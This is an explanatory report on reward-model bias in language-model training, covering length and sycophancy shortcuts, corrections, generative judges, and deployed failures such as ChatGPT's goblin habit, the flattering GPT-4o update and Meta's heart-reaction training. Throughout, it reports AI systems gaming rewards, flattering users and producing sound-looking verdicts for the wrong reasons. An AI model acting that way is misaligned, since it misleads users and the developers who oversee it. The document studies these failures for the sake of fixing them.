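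Together, the three repairs reduced accuracy only slightly, from an average of 70.1% to 69.3% on RewardBench 2. But α needs tuning. In one test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct and incorrect answers and measured how well the reward model's preference for high confidence correlated with correctness. For one reward model, a full correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, it reduced the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while a half-strength correction left it unchanged.

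This method is worth trying first when a feature is easy to add to example answers and readers don't want it rewarded. A few hundred prompts are enough. The researchers computed directions from 293 prompts, then picked the best of 64 answers to each new prompt. The average correlation between length and score among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

### What subtraction cannot remove

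The same correction worked less well for flattery. When the user suggested a wrong answer to questions that each reward model had answered correctly, the models sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement made them side with the user less often, not only when the user was wrong but also when the user was right. In the formula, the direction for agreement overlaps with directions that carry useful information, so subtracting it also removes some of that information.

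The reward models were also sensitive to the style of particular language models. For 4,800 answers, the researchers measured how much more probability one language model assigned to each answer than a panel of others did, and compared this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with the style of some language models. Some of this correlation may reflect quality, if some models write better answers. The researchers think the bias will be hard to remove because it is entangled with content. It could affect training, since a policy that happens to write in the favoured style would earn extra reward.

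*One Bias After Another* predicts, but doesn't test, that abstract qualities such as fairness will be hard to fix with a linear correction. Good prose poses a different problem, because subtraction can only remove a preference that the reward model already has. In the gun-control example, the well-written answer scored just 0.05 points above the flat one. Subtracting a shortcut wouldn't make the reward model more sensitive to good writing. It could only make that small difference easier to see by removing larger ones that obscure it.

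### Other corrections

Some methods correct for many features at once. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) identified the units of a reward model whose activity tracks five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the question. They then fixed those units, under 2% of the total, at their median values. They compared this method with two older corrections for length. One subtracts a fixed penalty per character, and the other uses regression to estimate how the score depends on length, then subtracts the estimate. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the reward model FsfairX on RM-Bench when the correct answer has the more elaborate style ("easy") and when the wrong one does ("hard").

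| Correction | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 49.8 |
| Penalty per character | 82.4 | 59.6 |
| Regression on length | 59.6 | 80.1 |
| Fixing the units | 89.0 | 49.0 |

The regression turned this reward model's preference for elaborate answers into a preference for plain ones that was about half as strong. Fixing the units avoided this reversal but hardly changed anything on this test.

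The units mattered more in training. Shinoda and colleagues used a corrected reward model with 2 billion parameters to choose training pairs for a Llama policy. The policy's win rate was 50.1%, compared with 47.5% using the uncorrected model and 49.6% using a reward model with 70 billion parameters. The penalty per character shortened the answers by more than a quarter and lowered the win rate to 40.2%. A language model judged these comparisons, so they may understate how much readers like shorter answers.

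Retraining the reward model is the next option, and it takes more resources. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) attach a second small network to the reward model. This network learns to predict the unwanted feature, such as which of two answers is longer, from the reward model's internal states. Training then adjusts the reward model so that it still predicts people's choices but the second network predicts the feature poorly. This can remove patterns that don't lie along a single direction. The researchers report less bias in length, format and flattery, and better policies. The method suits developers who have the original preference data and still find bias after the simpler correction.

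### How a correction can move the problem

When a developer stops rewarding one shortcut, training still pushes the policy towards whatever else scores well. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows what can follow. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model near the top of public rankings, and subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = score − λ · (tokens / 100)

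They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies for 600 steps at each setting. The table compares the results with no penalty (λ = 0) and with λ = 8.

| Measure | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the policy stated in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well that confidence separated right answers from wrong (0.5 is guessing) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
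| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but the policy also became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. A developer who checked only length and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, would have called the correction a success, because MMLU accuracy didn't change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

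Confidence most likely rose because hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already tend to prefer answers without it. Accuracy may also have fallen because a shorter answer leaves less room to work something out. The penalty was heavy, and a lighter one might have done less harm. With λ at 8, an answer gains 2.7 points over another that is 34 tokens longer. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of that size means that 94% of people would prefer the higher-scoring answer.

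Length is also correlated with flattery. The same researchers examined 14,375 replies by eight language models to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. A length penalty could therefore encourage endorsement, although the researchers found no significant change in flattery in the training experiment.

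### Why a fixed test set cannot certify a cure

*Reward Bias Substitution* also proves that no score on a fixed test set can distinguish a cure from a substitution. The proof varies only the starting model. The test answers, their true quality, the reward model and the correction stay the same, and so does every score that a developer could compute from them. The researchers construct four starting models for which the same correction has different results. With the first, quality improves and no other bias shifts. With the second, quality improves but another bias shifts. With the third, another bias shifts and quality doesn't improve. With the fourth, quality falls although no other bias shifts.

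A length penalty can also change how often a model gives confident answers, depending on the starting model, as an invented example shows. Suppose the penalty takes one point off every long answer, and the reward model otherwise scores all answers the same. One starting model writes long answers half the time, and its long answers are always hedged and its short ones always confident. With β at 1, the optimal policy writes short answers 73% of the time, so the share of confident answers rises from 50% to 73%. A second starting model also writes long answers half the time, but it hedges half of its answers at either length. Its optimal policy also writes short answers 73% of the time, but the share of confident answers stays at 50%. Any set of test answers would get the same penalised scores in both cases.

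The theorem applies when the test answers come from somewhere other than the starting model, as they do in public benchmarks. Passing such a test can't prove that a correction worked, although the theorem doesn't imply that corrections usually fail.

The researchers found this gap in practice when they re-examined the regression on length that Shinoda and colleagues had also tested. Over a whole set of answers, the regression cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, and in that comparison the four newer reward models all ended up giving longer answers lower scores. For three of them, the link between length and score was stronger than before the correction. The direction-based method did better, with gains on four of five reward models, but the two papers share several authors, so this isn't an independent confirmation.

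A survey covered 30 published works on correcting reward bias. Five show true quality falling in some setting, two of them only when the survey's researchers re-tested them. Another twelve found that the trained policy's quality improved, but didn't report enough about what else had changed. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the change in the policy's quality, and none of the 30 measured how confident the trained policy had become. Many of these corrections may have worked, but the evidence is missing.

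### Checking the policy's own answers

The same paper proves that the gap closes if the developer also looks at what the policy writes with and without the correction. It recommends running the corrected reward model in best-of-n or a short training run, with at least two starting models from different families. The developer should then report accuracy together with any change in length, confidence and flattery. A developer who cares about bias and style should also report changes in political slant and in readers' ratings of the prose. The check covers only the qualities the developer measures, so other biases can still grow.

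A correction often shrinks or stretches the reward model's scores, so their size also needs checking. Multiplying every score by a positive number has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing the KL penalty coefficient β by that number. If a correction halves all the scores, the effect is the same as doubling the KL penalty. The policy will then look less biased partly because it has learned less of everything, including what people wanted. A test that only counts correct rankings can't detect this, because rescaling the scores doesn't change the rankings.

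A short best-of-n trial costs far less than a full training run, so there is little reason to skip it. The main expense is paying the readers who judge the results.

### Replacing the score with a generative judge

When the desired quality barely affects the reward model's score, a developer needs a different source of reward. A generative judge can apply a written standard, as in the political consistency training by Phan and colleagues, and one achieved the best result on WritingPreferenceBench. Such judges are slower because they may write thousands of tokens, while an ordinary reward model computes a single number. It is unclear whether generative judges still judge better when used as the reward in training.

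Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested this on story writing. They trained a judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes as labels. Its choices matched the votes on 79% of new pairs, and they used it as the gold standard. They then trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on its choices. Some wrote out their reasoning before choosing, while others only named the better story. To train a policy, the researchers repeatedly drew two new stories from it, had a small judge choose one, and made the policy more likely to produce the chosen story.

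At every size, the judges that reasoned were more accurate on the fixed test. But the judges that only named a winner trained the better policy in seven of eight settings, when the gold judge rated each policy at its peak. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about two in three comparisons. Policies trained by the reasoning judges later fell 130 points from their peaks on average, compared with 60 for the others. More training could also make a judge more accurate but worse at training policies. One judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of itself with 82.3%.

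These results don't show that judges shouldn't reason, because the two kinds of judge also learned by different methods. The gold judge only named winners, so it may share preferences with the small judges that did the same. When the researchers had another language model compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, the non-reasoning side won 42, close to half. No people judged the stories. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that accuracy on a fixed test doesn't show which judge a developer should train with.

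The clearest result for style comes from one setting in which the highest-rated version of the policy began 94% of its stories with the same line. The gold judge still rated that policy highly. A judge that sees two stories at a time cannot detect that nearly all the others share the opening, and someone who reads only one story might also find it good. A reward computed from one answer or one pair cannot penalise errors of style that appear only across many answers.

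Making the judge larger helped more reliably than making it reason. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, the best non-reasoning judge was the largest, at 14 billion. Training the judge on preferences also helped. With a non-reasoning judge that lacked this training, the policy peaked at 476 points, compared with 961 for a trained judge of the same size.

### What the judge gets to see

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of a companion chatbot to sound human. Prompted language models were poor judges of this. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly identified whether a person or a machine had written a line only 42% to 51% of the time. The researchers therefore trained two judges. One took only the reply as input, and the other also took the conversation before it.

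On the test set, the judge without context scored 90.8% and the judge with context 89.5%. The researchers also tested both on replies that had fooled earlier judges during training. The judge without context recognised 90.6% of these, and the judge with context only 31.3%. By either test, a developer would have chosen the judge without context. But in training, the policy heavily exploited its weaknesses, producing replies that sounded natural but didn't follow from the conversation. The researchers report that only the judge with context was usable, though they give no measurements of this difference.

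A judge that isn't given the question can't penalise an answer for ignoring it. Similarly, whether "gun safety" is a slanted term may depend on whether the user said it first, which a neutrality classifier can't determine from the answer alone.

Zhang and colleagues also needed a reward for empathy in Echo-N1, and they compared a generative judge with an ordinary 72-billion-parameter reward model. The ordinary model was more accurate on the test set (98.0% against 93.3%). But the preferred answers in its training data tended to be longer, and policies trained on it soon wrote as much as the length limit allowed. With the generative judge, the reward rose steadily and the policies did not lengthen their answers in this way.

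Two changes delayed gaming of the ordinary reward model. The first rewarded the policy for beating a fixed reference answer instead of for a high score, and gaming then began after about 4,000 training samples instead of 3,000. The second replaced the probability of beating the reference with a plain yes or no. The generative judge had both features built in, so its reasoning may explain only part of its advantage. Both changes are easy to add to an existing reward model, so a developer could try them before switching to a generative judge.

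### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A judge that writes a rubric before deciding lets people read its criteria, but training usually rewards only the final choice. The judge can therefore learn to pick the longer answer and write criteria that justify the pick. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, using comparisons for which people had explained their preferences. Training on the final choice alone raised the judge's accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9%, but its accuracy on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

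One remedy is to train the judge with a separate model that assesses one criterion at a time and never sees the judge's final choice. The judge earns reward for agreeing with this model on each criterion. Together with guidance from reference rubrics, this raised the judge's accuracy to 65.8% on the criteria and 76.7% on the final choice. A developer who used the judge's verdict on fairness by itself would therefore still get a wrong verdict about a third of the time, even though the judge usually picks the better answer.

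RightDiff, the judge by Chen and colleagues that sorts differences into material and immaterial ones, attacks the same problem from another side. To create its training examples, a large language model first listed the differences between two answers. It then had to write the criteria from that list alone, without seeing the answers again, so that it couldn't tailor them to a favourite. In the next stage, the judge's reward was

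reward = (1 if the choice is correct, otherwise 0) × (share of the reference differences that the judge found)

A judge that picks the right answer and finds three of four reference differences receives a reward of 0.75. If it picks the wrong answer, it receives nothing, even if its list of differences is good. To stop the judge from gaming this reward, the researchers counted only as many of its claims as there were reference differences and let each claim match only one difference. Without the limit on claims, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

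Training the judge on the final choice alone raised the share of correct choices made for the wrong reasons from 11.5% to 21.6%, while training with RightDiff's reward lowered it to 5.1%. Reasons counted as wrong if they didn't match reference reasons written by another language model. Policies trained on RightDiff's choices also did slightly better than those trained with a strong ordinary reward model, with win rates of 47.1% versus 44.8% on one benchmark and 56.4% versus 55.1% on another.

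RightDiff treats most differences of style as immaterial, which is a drawback for a developer who cares about prose, but the method doesn't require this. The developer could define clumsy wording and loaded terms as material differences and create the training examples again. This would take a lot of compute, since the researchers had a 397-billion-parameter model annotate about 109,000 pairs, but it would need no new human labels if the existing ones already reflect those qualities.

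None of this stops a policy from gaming the rubric, as in the experiment described earlier, because even a more faithful judge can't apply a criterion that nobody wrote.

The way a developer combines grades on several criteria also matters. Phan and colleagues multiplied the grades, which suits qualities that a good answer must have, such as fairness. If the grades were added, excellent prose could make up for bias.

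### Going back to people

All the repairs described so far depend on a standard that somebody has already recorded. New human labels cost the most, but they are worth buying when the policy has started to write answers unlike any that people have judged, or when only careful readers notice the remaining errors.

The labels should cover the policy's current replies, because labels on old failures aren't enough. In Echo-N1, the judge without context could recognise nine in ten of the replies that had exploited its predecessors, but the policy found a different way to exploit it. Labels on the new replies would have exposed the fault, because a person who reads the conversation sees at once that a reply doesn't follow from it.

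When to collect new labels depends on the policy. When Raychev and colleagues trained policies with a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the two smallest policies were still near their best when training ended, at about step 460. The policy with 4 billion parameters peaked at around step 320, and the one with 8 billion at around step 130. If that pattern holds more widely, a stronger policy will need new labels sooner, and the developer should plan to collect them more often.

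A round of data collection needn't be large if it targets one quality. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their neutrality reward model on 300 answers from four writers, and Ziegler and colleagues needed 5,000 quick choices for a style task. The $500,000 that Lambert cites for a smaller vendor contract is for general preference data.

Expert labels cost more per item, but they can contain information that language models lack. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, had professional screenwriters choose the better story in more than 4,000 pairs. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge each pair twice, with the order of the stories swapped. It chose the screenwriter's preferred story both times in only about 1,400 pairs, or roughly 35%. Random guessing would give 25%. Newer models would probably do better, but labels from this one would have missed many of the screenwriters' preferences.

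The researchers began training their own judge on the 1,400 pairs, with Gemini's explanations. They then trained it on the pairs Gemini had failed on, using the screenwriters' choices as the answers. On 500 new pairs, the finished judge agreed with screenwriters 68% of the time (margin of error about 4 points), which is well above chance but far from reliable. It was still useful for training, as Li and colleagues report that a policy trained on it wrote better stories than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

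Because screenwriters are expensive, the team also added pairs on which several language models agreed. These pairs make the dataset larger without adding subtler comparisons. If every model picks the same option regardless of the order in which the two are shown, the difference between the options is probably obvious, or else the models share a preference that the screenwriters might not.

Expert review is more useful on pairs where the judge's verdicts are inconsistent. For RightDiff, Chen and colleagues had an early version of the judge evaluate each pair eight times and kept the pairs it got right two to six times. A developer without labels could run the judge repeatedly and send experts the pairs on which its verdicts split. Suppose a policy writes 10,000 political answers, 500 of them subtly slanted, and experts can review only 500. A random sample would contain about 25 slanted answers.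 If the judge's verdicts split on 1,000 answers, including 300 of the slanted ones, reviewing 500 from that group would find about 150.

The judge is consistently wrong about the other 200 slanted answers, and this method never reaches them. If the experts used 100 of their 500 reviews on a random sample of the remaining 9,000 answers, they would find about two. That is too few to estimate how many slanted answers the judge misses, but enough to show that it misses some, and the experts can then say what the two have in common.

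Someone also has to choose the experts. Screenwriters can plausibly judge which of two stories is better told, but no profession has the same standing to judge whether an account of gun control is fair. Zhang and colleagues faced a similar problem with empathy, because outside annotators tended to judge replies by their own preferences. They therefore asked the people who had taken part in the original conversations to check the results. For a political answer, the closest equivalent is to ask supporters of each side whether it states their case as they would, and to record each side's responses separately.

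## Catching errors of style in deployed models

Some errors of style pass every test before release and are noticed only when millions of people use the model. They are easy to miss in a single response because one odd metaphor does no harm and most readers enjoy a compliment the first time. OpenAI has described two such cases in ChatGPT, and researchers at Meta produced a similar one in a live experiment.

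### A reward for playfulness

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes ChatGPT's habit of using the words "goblin" and "gremlin". After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

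The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again, this time looking at where the words appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a personality. One of these, "Nerdy", used a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) to request playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

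The system prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI used its coding tool, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

This figure counts datasets, so it doesn't give the size of the extra reward. The outputs also differed in other ways. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, which the reward was meant to encourage. But under strong optimisation, a small, consistent advantage is enough to make a rare phrase common, whether the model is rewarded for the word itself or for something that usually comes with it.

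### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied this reward only to answers written with the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the prompt.

A developer who tracks only the Nerdy personality's share of goblin mentions can miss growth in the habit elsewhere. Suppose goblins appear in 7.8% of Nerdy answers and 0.1% of all others, which fits the shares that OpenAI reports. If both rates triple, Nerdy still accounts for two thirds of all mentions. The developer has to track the rate outside Nerdy to see the increase there.

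The words then got into the training data for later models, because developers often reuse a model's own answers as training examples. The GPT-5.5 examples contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also found "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" among the overused words, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which forbids talk of these creatures, or any other animals, unless they are clearly relevant. The instruction left the underlying tendency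 in place, and OpenAI published a command that let users remove it and see the goblins again.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied why some habits stay in the setting where a model learned them and others spread. They trained two small models to adopt one of four habits, such as mentioning goblins, under 15 different system prompts. A habit tended to stay more confined when the prompt moved the model's internal state further from its default. The correlation was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

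Earlier training also affected how closely a habit stayed tied to its prompt. A model that learned sycophancy under a special prompt was normally sycophantic 20.7 percentage points more often under that prompt than under others. The gap shrank to 7.4 points if the researchers had first trained the model to mention goblins without any system prompt. A developer therefore can't assume that habits confined to one personality in one version of a model will stay confined to it in the next.

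The same paper tests a way to confine a habit. It adds a second term to the training loss:

loss = task loss with the special prompt + KL(π₀ ‖ π) without it

This term, unlike the ordinary KL penalty, holds the policy π close to the starting model π₀ only in the default setting and leaves it free to change under the special prompt. A model trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" did so in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under other prompts. Adding the term changed these rates to 61.0% and 4.5%. The models tested had 4 and 8 billion parameters and learned the habit by imitating examples, so the result may not hold for a large model that learns a habit from a reward.

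### Training on users' reactions

The goblin reward came from OpenAI's idea of a nerdy personality. A developer can instead reward whatever users respond to, which seems to avoid the gap between what labellers and readers prefer. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* with Meta's chatbot, whose users can react to a reply with a heart ("love").

Users give love reactions to about 0.1% of replies. The researchers collected a million examples, raised the share with love reactions to 10%, and trained a classifier to estimate the chance that a reply would receive one. They then scored ten earlier versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in love reactions they had produced among real users.

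Next they trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter policy. All three used the same helpfulness and safety rewards, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, and differed only in the weight on the love score. Each version answered about a million prompts from real users.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average love score from the classifier | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Love reactions from users, against weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
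| Average score from the helpfulness reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users gave more hearts, as the classifier predicted. The classifier's score rose by 18% and 33%, somewhat more than the real reactions did. The replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

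But the policy also learned to end conversations. Users often give a heart as they leave, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. With the weight at 0.3, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to a user who had typed something unclear. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. At the highest weight, the chatbot received about 280 more hearts per million replies and said "bye" in about 20,800 more of them.

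Han and colleagues had checked in advance for the best-known shortcut, length. The classifier's scores barely correlated with it, and reply length changed by no more than 2%. They found no visible reward hacking at the weight of 0.1, but "bye" had already become almost three times as common. Counting the word revealed the problem earlier than reading the replies did.

They limited the damage by trying several weights. They also propose, but have not tested, rewarding love reactions only when a reply also scores high for helpfulness. A goodbye would then earn the reward when the user is leaving, but seldom in the middle of a conversation.

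### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

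Adding a second reward can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 0.6 points above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer 0.9 points ahead. If the developer adds the ratings with a weight of 0.5, the candid answer still leads by 0.15 points. With a weight of 0.8, the flattering answer leads by 0.12 points, so training favours it even though neither reward has changed.

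OpenAI's tests of the new version on fixed prompts generally looked good, as did a trial with a small share of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, reports that these users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model based on the favorable results.

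In both accounts, people had noticed a fault that the metrics didn't show, but the accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI said that hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy before the release.

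OpenAI completed the release on a Friday. Users complained at once, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. A rollback removes only the faults that the latest update introduced, and the previous version was also too flattering, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept that version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier ones.

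OpenAI then changed its rules for releases. Behaviour problems, including problems with personality, can now block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good. The company also added sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback, and promised to announce subtle updates as well as large ones.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring each answer for sycophancy and using that score as a reward in training. On fixed test conversations, the main GPT-5 model's sycophancy score was 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. If the same grader supplied both the training reward and these results, the results probably overstate the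 improvement. Still, drops of this size suggest that a reward aimed at one specific trait can correct a fault that a general measure of approval had encouraged.

Some users then complained that GPT-5 was cold. How warm the model should be is still unsettled. According to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's free service again in October 2026 to make answers shorter and less flattering.

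### Mistaken predictions and passing approval

A reward model can fail in use either because it mispredicts people's reactions or because it correctly predicts reactions that are a poor guide to what people want. The policy's behaviour may look the same in both cases, but the fixes differ.

In *Lecture 9* of his course, Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. A policy that overoptimises earns more reward, even on new prompts. He calls this a measurement problem. The GPT-4o update fits that description, since users in the trial liked the answers, as the ratings implied they would. A more accurate model of thumbs-up ratings would have favoured flattery at least as much.

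To tell which failure they have, developers can show users new answers from the trained policy and compare their reactions with the reward model's predictions. If users react less favourably than predicted, the reward model needs fresh labels on the policy's current answers. If they react as predicted, more labels of the same kind won't help, and developers have to ask raters a different question.

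Meta's experiment seems to contain both failures. Overall, users gave more hearts, roughly as predicted. But the classifier had learned about "bye" mainly from conversations that were ending anyway, so it probably overrated goodbyes that came mid-conversation. Comparing predicted and actual hearts for those replies alone would show whether it did.

An obvious alternative is to ask how satisfied people are later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with habits that become tiresome, such as mentioning goblins, but it may not help with flattery. In a Stanford study published in *Science* and described by Tom's Guide, 11 models sided with people describing personal dilemmas 49% more often than humans did. The 2,400 participants preferred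 the flattering answers and came away more convinced that they were right. Someone persuaded in this way could still be satisfied a month later.

Flattery has to be judged by someone other than the user being flattered, such as a reader with no stake in the dispute. The same applies to political slant. A user who shares an answer's slant may well give it a heart, and a developer who trains on hearts won't learn whether the other side would call the answer fair.

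Users might approve of each creature metaphor a model writes and still tire of them by the hundredth, so the developer has to measure how often the model uses them.

### Checks before release

The easiest check is to compare how often each word or phrase appears in answers from the old and new versions of the model. Rare words require many answers. Suppose a word appears in one answer in 10,000 and the new version doubles that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 235,000 answers from each version. Checking 10,000 words at once requires a stricter threshold to avoid hundreds of false alarms, which raises the number to about 880,000 answers from each version.

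Looking at each setting separately can make errors of style much easier to detect. If goblins appear in 7.8% of answers from one personality, about 260 answers per version are enough to detect a doubling. The developer should also compare two samples from the same version to see how much the results vary by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave a different answer in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases when asked again.

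Word counts can miss sycophancy. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) points out that finding it requires comparing what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted. A count would catch "Great question!" at the top of every answer, but it would miss soberly worded praise for a terrible business plan.

When a word or phrase has become more common, the next step is to find which reward encourages it. OpenAI compared outputs that happened to contain the word with outputs that didn't. A developer can control the comparison better by using Reber and colleagues' double rewrite method to remove the word from some answers and add it to others, then scoring every version with each reward separately. The developer should record both the size and direction of the average score gap between versions with and without the word.

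Developers should run both comparisons outside the setting where a reward applies. If the reward applies to one personality, they should test the default chatbot and the other personalities after every round of training. They should also search the policy's answers for the habit before reusing them as training data, since reusing them could pass goblins from one model to the next.

These comparisons need realistic prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations from users who allow this, removing the old model's last reply and having the new model write a replacement. OpenAI used this method to predict how often its models would show 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as lying about using tools. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst were off by a factor of about 10. None of the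 20 behaviours concerned style, but the method could count metaphors just as easily. It can't measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000. It also replaces only one reply per conversation, so it would miss a habit that becomes annoying when repeated over many turns.

Testers sometimes say that a model feels wrong even though it passes every metric. The newsletter Interconnects notes that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals to check before the GPT-4o release, and that relying on qualitative judgement against them feels risky. Testers' objections are still useful evidence, even though some are false alarms. Suppose that one in ten updates that pass every metric has a serious fault, and that testers object to 60% of the faulty updates and 10% of the sound ones. An update they object to then has a 40% chance of a serious fault, which is easily enough to justify a delay.

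The delay gives the developer time to turn the objection into a test. If testers say a model praises too much, the developer can write a few hundred prompts containing bad ideas and count how many the old and new versions each endorse. One user did this informally after the GPT-4o release by asking about a café that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

### Watching the model in use

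After a model is released, users' reactions are more useful for finding its faults than for rewarding it. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used language models to find places in ChatGPT conversations where the user's mood got worse and to assess whether the chatbot had caused it. In such conversations, the chatbot was about twice as likely as in others to break OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. One purely stylistic fault was that the chatbot ended almost every message with the same offer to do more, eight times in a row, until the user told it to stop.

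OpenAI doesn't train the policy to improve users' moods, so training doesn't reward it for manipulating this signal. However, the search can miss flattery, which tends to improve the user's mood, and political answers that confirm the user's opinions, which may do the same. To catch these, a developer needs readers to judge a random sample of conversations, including ones that left the user in a good mood.

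A provider can update a model without changing its name, so companies that build products on that model need to repeat their tests of tone and fairness on a schedule, even when no new version has been announced. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed.
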